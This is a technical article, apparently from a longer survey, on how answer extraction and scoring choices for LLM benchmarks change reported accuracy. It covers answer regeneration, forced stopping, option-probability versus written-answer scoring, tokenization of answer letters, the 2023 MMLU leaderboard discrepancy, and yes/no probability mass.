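| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek, Llama 8B | DeepSeek, Qwen3 8B |
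|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished responses | 2.8% | 2.9% | 6.2% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Accuracy needed on them | over 100% | 75% | 61% | 86% | 71% |
| Accuracy with no reasoning | 78.4% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 53.0% | 66.2% |
| Gain, model's own extra call | 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gain, small model's extra call | 4.2 to 4.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 | −0.3 to 0.4 | 2.7 to 4.1 | 2.0 to 2.7 |

For Qwen3-32B, the best rule must have missed many answers that were already in the responses. Unfinished responses can't explain the gain, because regeneration would have added 1.8 points even if it had got every one of them right. A tiny model also achieved nearly the whole gain from the same responses, and it presumably couldn't have answered many of the questions that Qwen3-32B found hard. DeepSeek's Llama model looks similar, since it would have needed to get 86% of its unfinished responses right to explain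 its gain, and it gets only 53% of all questions right without reasoning.

For Qwen3-8B, by contrast, much of the 1.2-point gain could come from new answers rather than answers already in the reasoning. The extra call would have needed only 61% accuracy on unfinished responses to produce that gain, which is less than the model scores with no reasoning. The gain also almost disappears when a small model makes the call. This evidence isn't conclusive, because unfinished responses probably come from harder questions, and a small model may simply be worse at reading long reasoning.

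Using a stronger model for the extra call can also distort the score. When Qwen3 models made the call for DeepSeek's Llama model, its score rose from 68.8% to between 71.2% and 72.5%. The reasoning was the same, so the Qwen3 models either extracted the answers from it more accurately or supplied their own. When DeepSeek's Qwen3-based model made the call for the three Qwen3 models, their scores fell by 2 to 4 points. These figures support Jo and colleagues' recommendation that the model under test make its own extra call.

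### What human labels can settle

Jo and colleagues also hand-labelled the answer given by the reasoning in 300 MMLU responses, from three of the models, where regeneration and the rule disagreed. Regeneration matched the labels far more often than the rule did, which is good evidence that it recovers the answer the reasoning gave. But the comparison leaves out responses that gave no definite answer or more than one letter, where the extra call would have to produce an answer or choose one.

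The paper reports that, in the GSM8K disagreements checked, regeneration was correct in 16.3% and the rule in 6.1%, so both were wrong in more than three quarters of them.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, offers a more direct look at what a model does when it reads finished reasoning. Garcia took worked solutions to GSM8K problems, changed the reasoning, the final answer line or both, and had models give an answer. Qwen3-8B was right this often, with 150 problems in each condition:

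| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 35.3% |
| Wrong reasoning | 98.7% | 4.7% |

The model mostly repeated the stated answer, which is what an evaluator wants from an extraction step. It was clearly relying on the text, since it could solve only about 1% of these problems from the question alone.

Larger models behaved differently. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, Qwen2.5-32B followed the wrong line only 1% of the time and gave the right answer 94% of the time. If a model like this reasons correctly but writes down the wrong result, forced continuation may correct the error, even though a careful human reader would mark the response wrong. The models didn't write the solutions used in this experiment, so they may be more or less likely to follow final lines they wrote themselves.

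One way to discourage new answers is to hide the question. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) used GPT-4o to extract answers from other models' responses, and showed it only the response because GPT-4o sometimes answered the question itself when the response was unclear. Answer Regeneration includes the question. This is useful at least on MMLU, where some responses give the text of an option without its letter, and the model needs the list of options to find the letter. Wang and Zhou's matching step is another safeguard. An evaluator could also count how often the regenerated answer appears nowhere in the reasoning.

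### Why is a sensible ranking weak evidence?

Under the best extraction rules, Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-32B on MMLU. Regeneration put the three Qwen3 models in order of size, which Jo and colleagues take as a sign that regeneration's scores are closer to the models' true abilities. Larger models in a family usually perform better, so the ordering is weak evidence for this claim.

Even very poor extraction rules can rank models in the same order. On GSM8K, the strict rule ranked the Qwen3 models by size, although it scored all of them below 4%. On MMLU-Pro, the answer-phrase rule produced the expected order while scoring each of the three models at least 7 points below regeneration.

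The order of the scores also doesn't show whether the extra call recovers the answer from the model's reasoning or produces a new one. Without reasoning, the three models score 78.4%, 75.7% and 72.2% on MMLU, which is again the order of size, so an extra call that didn't use the reasoning would still rank them this way. Evaluators who choose extraction methods because they confirm that bigger models are better will also have trouble noticing when a bigger model isn't better.

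### Early answering

Some researchers deliberately collect the answers that an evaluator should worry about, those a model gives before its reasoning is finished. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tests, cut each sample off after every sentence, and forced an answer at each cut. They added a cue asking for "the single, most likely answer" and read the probabilities of the options straight after it. If the answer after one sentence is the same as the answer after five, the last four sentences probably didn't affect it.

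Early answering is forced continuation with part of the reasoning missing. In tests of a 175-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on two sets of school science questions and a third similar test, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a test of algebra problems.

After an answer cue, a model will answer whether or not it has finished reasoning, and on an easy test the answer will usually be right. On the easier science test, Lanham and colleagues measured 96% accuracy both with and without reasoning. A right answer after the cue is therefore much better evidence that the cue recovered an answer reached by reasoning on AQuA, where the model got only 28% without reasoning, than on a test of facts.

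Researchers still use the method on current reasoning models. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cuts a reasoning trace partway through and compares the probabilities of options A through D. *Drop the Act* (2026) forces an answer after every step and calls the first step that yields the correct answer the "commitment point". It treats all later steps as performative, but notes that this concerns timing and doesn't establish whether the written steps caused the answer or logically support it. The hand evaluation in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) has a category for responses with a correct answer that the shortened reasoning doesn't support.

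An early answer also may not match the final one. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. Compared with having thinking switched off, Qwen3-8B said yes 37 points more often when stopped after 128 tokens of thinking, and 28 points less often when allowed to finish. They describe a forced answer as the result of an intervention rather than a reading of something the model had already decided.

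A model can be equally accurate under two methods and still give different answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model with an empty thinking block gave its usual answer on only 67% of questions, but was 1.9 points less accurate than with free reasoning.

### When evaluators force the model to stop

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models never stopped thinking on some prompts and had to be forced to answer after 32,000 tokens. Qwen3 models may tolerate being cut off better than most. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), training on examples both with and without thinking also taught them to answer from incomplete thinking.

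An answer cue can have a large effect on scores. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The model scored 0.6% with ordinary generation and 9.4% when the evaluators reserved the last tokens for a forced answer. Both methods had the same total limit of 4,216 tokens per problem, so a larger allowance can't explain the difference.

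Many comparisons don't isolate the effect of the cue. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the parse rate was 15 to 66 points higher with forced stopping in six combinations of model and test. But the forced runs could use up to 2,012 tokens and the others only 512, and the paper attributes the increase to both changes together.

Forcing can also change which model wins. *ThinkBit* (2026) compares compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

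| Version | Unforced, 32,000 tokens | Forced after 16,000 | Forced after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 90.2% | 90.0% | 74.2% |
| ThinkBit, 0.52 GB | 39.0% | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Q2_K, 0.78 GB | 27.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% |

The 0.52 GB version led by 11 points when the models had to finish unaided, but the lead vanished when they were forced to answer. It had led because it finished more of its reasoning, not because it could solve more of the problems. The forced scores are better for judging how much mathematical ability survives compression, while the unforced scores are more useful to someone who plans to run the model without a forced stop.

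How the reasoning is stopped also affects measured accuracy. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) cut reasoning at fixed fractions of its full length. In one condition they only closed the thinking block. In the other they also started the answer for the model, for example with `\boxed{`. After an early cut on a hard problem, models in the first condition often kept reasoning in the answer, which could grow to ten times its normal length. A score labelled "30% of the reasoning" may therefore include much more than 30%. Starting the answer with `\boxed{` tended to shorten mathematics answers but made them less accurate.

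Qwen3-1.7B sometimes gave its answer in the box and then explained it. When a model does this, an evaluator should take the first answer after the cue, as Kojima and colleagues did, not the last number.

Adding an empty thinking block can change a model's score. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested models on questions about images and video, both in the ordinary setting with thinking off and with a thinking prompt that contained an empty thought. Neither setting involves any reasoning. For Qwen3.8-27B and several Gemma-based models, whose two prompts differ by a line or a flag, accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the empty thought.

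### How much does the wording of the cue matter?

When a cue follows complete reasoning, its wording seems to matter little as long as it prompts the model for an answer. Luo and colleagues tried three cues on a reading test with Gemma-7B and kept everything else fixed. "So the answer is" scored 54.6%, "Therefore, the answer is" 54.5% and "Final answer:" 54.3%. Jo and colleagues also mention that small changes to "Answer:" made no significant difference.

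Wording has a slightly larger effect when the reasoning is incomplete. Qwen3 has its own phrase for cutting thinking short, which mentions limited time. When Kou and colleagues compared this phrase with a plain closing marker after 1,024 tokens, the share of "not all" answers differed by 2.6 points.

A cue that leads the model to write something other than an answer can greatly lower measured accuracy. In *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, Li, Qiu and Xu (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also accepts images, on 4,241 science questions. They put different phrases at the end of the prompt and compared the probabilities of the answer options before the model had written anything. With no added phrase, the model scored 80.8%. With "Let me think step by step." it scored 45.5% and chose option A 94% of the time. When they let the model write its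 reasoning and then extracted its choice, it scored 75.2%, even with 215 unreadable responses counted as wrong. "Answer:" worked well without any reasoning, because the next token after it is normally an answer.

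## How do scores from option probabilities differ from scores on written answers?

Li, Qiu and Xu's result shows that option-probability scoring can hide a kind of failure. The method returns an option even where the model would have written something else. In written answers, this failure would be obvious because the extraction rule would find nothing to extract.

### From probabilities to a choice

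Let x be the prompt and y the text of one option, with m tokens and c characters. An evaluator can give each option any of these scores and choose the option with the highest:

- option letter: P(letter | x)
- sum: S = log P(y | x), the total of the tokens' log-probabilities
- mean per token: S / m
- mean per character: S / c

Comparing the probabilities of option letters only makes sense if the prompt lists the options next to their letters. If the probabilities of the full option texts are compared instead, the prompt can give the question alone, and the model scores each option as a continuation without seeing the others. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the cloze formulation.

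A log-probability is never above zero, so each extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. The sum therefore tends to favour short options. Suppose one option has two tokens and another has four:

| | Two-token option | Four-token option |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of each token | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Sum | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| Mean per token | −1.0 | −0.6 |

The two-token option scores higher on the sum, with a probability of about 13.5% against 9.1%, but the four-token option scores higher on the mean. If the sum is divided by the number of characters, the four-token option scores higher only if it has more than 1.2 times as many characters as the two-token option. An advantage of counting characters is that the count is the same for every model, while two models may split the same option into different numbers of tokens.

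*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark with three options per question, divides each option's log-probability by its length so that a short answer such as "(0,0)" doesn't win just because it is short. But this average favors long options that contain stock phrases, because the predictable words in those phrases raise it. After "United States of", for example, the next word is nearly certain.

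### Competition between wordings

Scoring the full text of each option has another problem. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model might well continue with "a bathtub", which is sensible but not an option. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so any probability given to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath". With invented numbers, "bathtub" might get 0.50, "puddle" 0.03 and "whirlpool bath" 0.02. The evaluator would then record "puddle", the most probable of the options, even though the model put most of its probability on the right idea.

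This is surface-form competition. Holtzman and colleagues correct for it by asking how much the question raises the probability of each option. They divide the option's probability after the full question by its probability after a short neutral text x₀, such as "the answer is:". In logarithms,

score = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x₀)

This is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI). Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.0001 after the neutral text, and "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.00001. If the question makes "puddle" 300 times more likely and "whirlpool bath" 2,000 times more likely, then "whirlpool bath", the right option, gets the higher score.

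Holtzman and colleagues compared these formulas on the same models with the same question templates. These are some of their results for the largest version of GPT-3:

| Test | Sum | Mean per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |

The model is old, but the table shows that changing only the formula can shift accuracy by 24 points on HellaSwag and 25 on OpenBookQA. No formula is best on every benchmark. HellaSwag asks for the most likely continuation of a short passage, and PMI did worst there, possibly because it removes any credit for an ending that sounds plausible by itself. That plausibility is useful on HellaSwag, since GPT-3 chose the right ending 43.5% of the time without seeing the passage, compared with 25% for guessing.

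How often does competition between wordings really change an answer? Nobody can list every synonym of every option, but Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit the answer. They start from the option mass, the total probability that the model gives to all the permitted options. Competition can't have changed the choice if

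1 − option mass < P(top option) − P(second option)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The option mass is therefore 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for all other answers. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45, still below the 0.55 for "whirlpool bath".

They tested six models on three benchmarks. When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' choices, so the problem mainly concerns the cloze formulation. However, listing the options made two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, substantially less accurate, even though it raised their option mass. PMI generally lowered accuracy for the models that benefited from seeing the options, so it is a poor default for current chat models.

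### A space before the letter

A typical model has different tokens for the letter "D" with and without a leading space. Some published evaluations end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the letters with a leading space, while others include the space in the prompt ("Answer: ") and compare the probabilities of the bare letters.

*Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of tokenization that has nothing to do with Peter and colleagues' similarly named paper, tried both versions with 15 models. On MMLU, attaching the space to the letter raised every model's score, by between 0.1 and 2.5 points. That was enough to change the leader:

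| Model | Space in the prompt | Space attached to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |

The largest effect was on HellaSwag, where Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. Attaching the space to the letter presumably works better because tokenizers normally join a space to the word after it, so models rarely see a separate space token before a letter. A space at the end of the prompt can also harm written answers. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) found that it often made several base models end their output immediately.

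The effect shrinks once a model has reasoned. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, attaching the space raised accuracy by 2.5 points without reasoning and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points after reasoning. The wording of answer cues also matters little after complete reasoning.

### The MMLU dispute of 2023

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public ranking of open models noticed that LLaMA-65B, then a leading open model from Meta, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face investigated by running several models through three public implementations of the benchmark:

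- The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters.
- HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, had the model write a letter and checked it against the key.
- The lm-evaluation-harness library, which produced the scores in the ranking, compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of the letter and the option's text.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
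| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B scored below both of the larger LLaMA models under the original code and HELM, but above them under the harness. Falcon-7B scored about as well as guessing under the original code, but beat LLaMA-7B under the harness.

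The prompts also differed, so the method of comparison may not explain the whole 15-point gap for LLaMA-65B. The harness left out the line that names the subject and added "Choices:" before the options, though both it and HELM put "Question:" before the question. The order of the five solved examples could also vary. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, its MMLU scores ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Volunteers later rewrote the harness's MMLU test to match the original code, which solved the practical problem but didn't show how much each difference had contributed to the gap.

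The original code compared letter probabilities and HELM read the letter the model wrote, but their scores for these five models were never more than 2.4 points apart. The two methods are guaranteed to give the same answer only when the most probable next token is an answer letter. That was probably true in most cases here, because these were base models and the prompt contained five examples that each ended in a letter.

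HELM later dropped token probabilities from its MMLU ranking. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, explain that many commercial interfaces, including the one for Claude 3, don't provide them, so written letters were the only answers they could collect from every model. This method relied on replies starting with a letter, but instruction tuning led Claude 3 to reply in full sentences despite the five examples in its prompt. They had to add "Answer with only a single letter." to the prompt.

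### First tokens behind a chat template

Verma shows what can happen when an evaluator still relies on that assumption. The test used Qwen3-14B and a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, with four combinations of prompt and scoring method:

| Prompt | Scoring method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no examples | Written letter | 77.2% |
| Chat template, five examples | Written letter | 75.2% |
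| Plain text, five examples | Option probabilities | 75.8% |
| Chat template | First-token letter probabilities | 21.1% |

The third row shows that option probabilities worked well for this model with a plain prompt, which ended where an answer came next. After a chat template, the next token is the start of a reply, which may be an opening phrase or the beginning of a thinking block, but the scorer still compared the option letters at that position.

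The result is lower than the 25% expected from guessing. A method that picks the same letter on nearly every question scores roughly that letter's share of the answer key, which could be a little under a quarter. Counting the chosen letters would show whether this happened here. In Li, Qiu and Xu's test, the model did nearly always choose A.

The gap between written-letter and first-token scores was 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.6 points on Mistral-7B. Verma planned these tests for 500 questions. At that size, 1.6 points is a net difference of eight answers, so the Mistral gap may be noise. Verma didn't isolate why the models differ, but possible reasons include their chat templates, how their tokenizers handle letters, and their training after the base stage. Because the gap varies between models, an evaluator can't correct first-token scores by adding a fixed number of points.

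Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, distinguish two ways first-token scoring can fail. The model's response may begin with a word that isn't an option, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may begin with a letter that isn't the model's answer, as in "A possible answer could be C", where the first "A" is an article.

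Their remedy is an answer cue at the start of the model's reply: "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They compared the letter probabilities with and without this cue, and also recorded how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a letter. These are their MMLU results:

| Model | Top token is a letter | Accuracy | Top token is a letter, with cue | Accuracy, with cue |
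|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 63.1% | 99.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 68.9% | 97.0% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 65.1% | 61.9% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 76.4% | 41.2% | 79.7% |

Phi-4 would have started its reply with a letter on only about one question in ten, yet the most probable of the four letters was right 76.4% of the time. The ranking of the letters by probability can therefore be quite informative even when the model wouldn't write any of them. If a model would rarely start its reply with a letter, that is a reason to check the score, but it doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

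The cue raised Gemma-2-9B's MMLU accuracy from 33.9% to 72.1%. A prompt instruction to answer only with an option raised it almost as much, to 70.2%. The instruction was less reliable on other models, and it lowered Mistral-Nemo's score by 7 points. The cue never lowered an MMLU score in these tests, so it is a sensible addition for anyone who has to use first-token scoring with a chat model.

Cappelletti and colleagues also had the models write free answers on three other tests, and found that first-token scoring with the cue was often at least as accurate as scoring the written answers. They take this as a sign that the cue makes the two methods' answers more alike. But similar accuracy doesn't show that the answers agree. Checking agreement requires comparing the answers question by question.

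### Do the letters match what the model writes?

Two studies from 2024 compared the two scoring methods on instruction-tuned models. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six models MMLU questions and told them to reply with only a single letter. They took one answer from the first token's probabilities and used a separate, specially trained model to identify the answer in the written reply. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two answers differ.

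| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

For Mixtral, the two methods' accuracies differ by 0.4 points, but their answers differ on 9% of questions. In 1,000 questions, they would disagree on 90 but their total scores would differ by only four, because most disagreements cancel out or involve two wrong answers. Either method would do for measuring Mixtral's total score, but the choice matters for finding out which questions it gets right.

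Survey questions have no right answer, so mismatches between first-token choices and written answers can't cancel out in the same way. Wang, Ma and colleagues used 414 questions about public issues and found that the mismatch rate reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B, with many of the mismatches occurring because the written answer was a refusal. When the prompt included a dummy question with "Answer: C" to show the format, first-token scoring chose C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Those probabilities mostly reflected the example, so they would mislead a researcher who used them to describe the model's opinions.

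Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, then tested which kind of answer is more stable. They changed MMLU questions in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding typos, swapping words or reordering the options, and measured how much the answers varied. Their measure was entropy:

H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

P(a) is the share of runs that gave answer a. H is 0 if four runs all give the same answer and 1 if they split evenly between two answers.

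| Model | Mismatch rate | Typos: first token | Typos: written | Reordering: first token | Reordering: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were clearly more stable for the three models with high mismatch rates, but no more stable for Mistral. They were also more accurate, especially for Gemma 7B, which scored 50.8% on written answers and 30.2% on first tokens. In another test, the researchers added the options "I don't know", "Refuse" and "No correct answer". This changed nearly 70% of first-token answers in the worst case, and far fewer of the written ones. For Mistral, both kinds of answer changed about a quarter of the time.

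Some of the instability came from measuring the option probabilities at the first token of the reply, which often wasn't the answer letter. Llama 2 always began its reply with a space, and Gemma usually began with "Answer:" before giving a letter. Using the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the probabilities slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers. A published method for removing a model's preference for particular letters didn't close this gap either for the two models with mismatch rates above 50%.

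Written answers are an imperfect reference, because turning them into letters is also a form of answer extraction. The two studies report the same first-token score for Llama 2 7B, 34.9%, but give 41.0% and 43.1% for its written answers, so they evidently extracted the letters slightly differently.

### When are option probabilities worth using?

The usual argument for option probabilities is that they take less computation. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that scoring a full option takes one pass through the model, while writing a reply takes one pass per token. Scoring four options therefore takes four passes, and comparing only their letters takes one. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B's written solutions to GSM8K problems averaged about 290 tokens.

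But most of this saving comes from leaving out the reasoning. If the evaluator asks for a single letter, as HELM does, generating a written answer takes hardly more compute than comparing probabilities. If the model reasons first, the evaluator is measuring a different ability. In Jo and colleagues' MMLU tests, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score by nearly 9 points. For a reasoning model, a score without reasoning is a poor guide to how well the model does in normal use.

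The case for using option probabilities is much stronger for base models, which may not give a readable answer. Developers often compare small base models during training to decide which data to use for a larger one. Qian and colleagues studied such comparisons using 26 models, each with 2 billion parameters, trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text. They consider an evaluation setup good if its scores rise steadily during training, are well above chance and rank the models in a stable order.

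Researchers compared pairs of setups that differed in only one choice. For small models, scoring the full text of each option (the cloze formulation) won 76% of its comparisons and comparing option letters won 20%, probably because these models haven't yet learned how lettered questions work. For three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Using the probability of the correct option as the score, instead of a mark of 0 or 1, won 93% of comparisons for the small models. A model improves when its probability for the correct option rises from 5% to 20%, but its mark may stay at 0.

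These tests measure how steady a score is, not whether it is right. Scores from option probabilities can also depend heavily on the setup. Qian and colleagues show two reasonable setups that ranked six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders, reversing 12 of the 15 pairs. One setup compared the full texts of the options and the other compared their letters, but the setups also differed in normalisation, the measure of success and how they combined the tests, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one difference.

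The main objection to scoring chat models by option probabilities is that users never see those probabilities. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so it scores zero on written answers. First-token scoring gives it a letter for every question, and random letters would be right about 224 times. The zero is more useful to a company that wants to know what its customers will get, but it is a poor measure of what the model has learned, and a researcher who studies that might reasonably prefer the probabilities.

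The two kinds of score are related, but one is a poor substitute for the other. Bondielli and colleagues compared them on 51 models with 0.1 to 67 billion parameters and found a correlation of 0.54. Both scores rise with model size, which alone would produce some correlation, so the correlation among models of similar size may be weaker. The researchers found no significant difference in how fast the two scores rise with size, but this doesn't show that the rates are equal.

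Removing the question format changed the relationship between option-probability scores and written-answer scores. For 95 models, each option was turned into a statement, such as "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" followed by the option, and the statement with the highest average log-probability per token was taken as the model's answer. Small models often scored higher with this method than on written answers, but large models scored much lower with it, because written scores rose sharply with model size while statement scores rose only slowly. Part of the rise in written scores may come from larger models following the answer format better, since the extraction rule counted unclear replies as errors.

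The choice of method matters most when one table mixes the two. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* scores open models by option probabilities and closed models by their written answers. Any gap between an open and a closed model therefore includes the difference between the methods, which ranged from 1.6 to 56 points in Verma's tests. Scoring the open models on written answers too would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

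## How are yes/no questions scored by probability mass, and where does this mislead?

Some tests ask a model to judge one thing at a time, such as whether a statement is true or a sentence is grammatical. An evaluator can score these judgements by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as with options A to D. But the probability of "yes" is split among several spellings, each with its own token. A model that tends to prefer "yes" can also get many questions wrong even when it can tell the right cases from the wrong ones.

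### From tokens to an answer

For a prompt x, the calculation has four steps:

1. List the tokens that count as "yes" and the tokens that count as "no".
2. Add up the probabilities of all the yes tokens as the next token after x. The total, Y, is the probability mass of "yes". Do the same for "no" to get N.
3. Rescale the two so that they add up to one: p = Y / (Y + N).
4. Answer "yes" if p is above a threshold, usually 0.5.

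The option mass is Y + N. At a threshold of 0.5, rescaling doesn't change the answer, because p is above 0.5 exactly when Y is larger than N. Rescaling matters when the evaluator uses another threshold or treats p as a meaningful number. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with 4,407 statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". For a single answer, they took the more probable of "yes" and "no". They also interpreted a 90% probability of agreement as a population in which 90% of people would agree.

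The token list is part of the extraction rule, so evaluators should publish it. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for methods of explaining language models, gives both its list and its formulas. Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, count only "Yes" and "No", each with and without a leading space, so they miss lowercase "yes". A longer list can bias the score if it covers one answer more fully than the other, for example by adding "Yeah", "Sure" and "Correct" for yes but only "Nope" for no.

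A token can also be the start of a longer answer with a different meaning. For example, "No doubt about it" begins with "No" but means yes. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, describes the same problem with numbers, where the token "1" may be the start of "12". Multiplying the probability of "1" by the probability that the next token isn't a digit corrects for this.

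Software usually returns log-probabilities, which the evaluator has to convert to probabilities before adding. If two spellings of an answer each have a probability of 0.25, their combined mass is 0.50. Adding their logarithms would be equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.0625.

### Two spellings against one

Suppose the model gives these probabilities for its next token:

| Token | Probability |
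|---|---|
| "Yes" without a leading space | 0.25 |
| "Yes" with a leading space | 0.25 |
| "No" | 0.40 |
| Everything else | 0.10 |

Here Y is 0.50 and N is 0.40, so p is about 0.56 and the recorded answer is "yes". But greedy generation, which always takes the most probable token, would write "No". Lin uses these numbers to warn that the two methods can disagree.

Which answer is right depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the software sampled replies from these probabilities, about half would begin with "yes" and 40% with "no", so the summed score correctly identifies the more common reply. The summed score is wrong for a product that uses greedy generation, because every user who sent this prompt would get "No".

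### Why report option mass?

Suppose another prompt gives "yes" a mass of 0.03 and "no" a mass of 0.02. Then p = 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.60, and the evaluator records 60% yes, although 95% of the probability is on other replies. The model's most likely reply may be "It depends". A prompt that gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.40 produces the same p.

The score is also much more sensitive to small shifts in probability when the option mass is low. If 0.01 of probability moves from "yes" to "no", the first prompt's score falls from 60% to 40% and the answer changes, while the second prompt's score falls only to 59%.

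The value of p alone doesn't distinguish these two prompts, so evaluators should also report option mass for each model and prompt, including how often it is low. An average is not enough, because the median could be 0.99 even if the model would hardly ever answer yes or no to a tenth of the questions.

As with the option letters that Phi-4 seldom wrote, p can still be informative when the option mass is low.

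### A lean towards "yes"

Yes-bias is a general tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question. A simple way to model it is to multiply the odds of "yes", Y / N, by the same number on every question. Here are six invented questions, before and after multiplying the odds by 4:

| Correct answer | p without bias | p with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Yes | 0.55 | 0.83 |
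| No | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| No | 0.15 | 0.41 |

A threshold of 0.5 classifies all six questions correctly without the bias. The bias pushes two of the "no" questions above 0.5, which lowers accuracy to 67%. The ranking of the questions doesn't change, and a threshold of 0.8 would classify all six correctly again.

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting half. In this example, AUC is 1 in both columns, so the bias changes accuracy but not AUC. Someone who reports only accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 could wrongly conclude that the model has lost a third of its knowledge.

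Real biases are less regular. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 open models from four families on two sets of questions with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. One set asks about general knowledge ("Does an iguana bask in the sun?"), and the other asks about a situation that the prompt has just described. They measured bias as the number of "yes" answers a model gave minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions. This measure is 1 if a model always says "yes" and −1 if it always says "no".

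When the prompt contained only the question, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on the general-knowledge set, but three of them leaned towards "no" on the other set. Adding an instruction and two solved examples also reversed the lean in some cases. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's yes-bias on one test and apply the figure to others.
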